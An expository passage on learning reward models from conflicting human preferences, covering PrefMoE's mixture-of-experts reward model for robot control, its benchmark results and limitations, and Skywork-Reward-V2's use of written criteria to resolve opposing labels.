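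Even a perfect forecast of what people prefer doesn't determine how a language model should respond. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a model that gives short answers 60% of the time gives a random person the kind they prefer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always giving short answers raises this to 60%, but the same 40% of people are always disappointed. Satisfying everyone requires identifying each user or asking what they want.

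One alternative is to learn several rewards. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot control. Its reward model has four parts, called experts, each of which scores a clip differently. Another small network sets each expert's weight based on the clip, and the final score is the weighted average. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with a penalty that keeps one expert from dominating.

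A reward model with four experts was trained on labels from 100 crowd workers for running and hopping tasks. Agents trained on the learned reward scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one expert and 67.3 for a version of RIME adapted to fixed data. With only ten annotators, four experts did about as well as one, and their advantage grew as the number of annotators increased. After a further 30% of the labels were flipped, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score and the one-expert model kept 74%.

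These results fit the idea that a single reward works less well when it has to average conflicting standards. But the weights in PrefMoE depend on the clip and not on the annotator, so each clip still has only one score. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model predicts the same probability for both, as an ordinary reward model does. Its experts can specialise in different kinds of movement, but they can't represent different people's preferences about the same movement. Part of the gain may come from a more flexible network.

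A single expert did better than several on two of the five robot-arm tasks, which ten people labelled. Yuan and colleagues argue that extra experts stop helping where annotators agree. They give the same explanation for a medium-sized maze, but their table shows four experts scoring higher than one there, 65.1 to 60.4. Their adapted RIME filter lowered the success rate on three of the robot-arm tasks compared with a basic reward model, and they suspect that it removed truly ambiguous pairs.

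Opposite labels can also result from an unclear question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting. Writing down what should count as better for each pair improved language models' labels and helped the team avoid training on conflicting preferences. If the reward model is also given that description, it can learn that the short answer is better for someone in a hurry and the long one for someone who wants the details.
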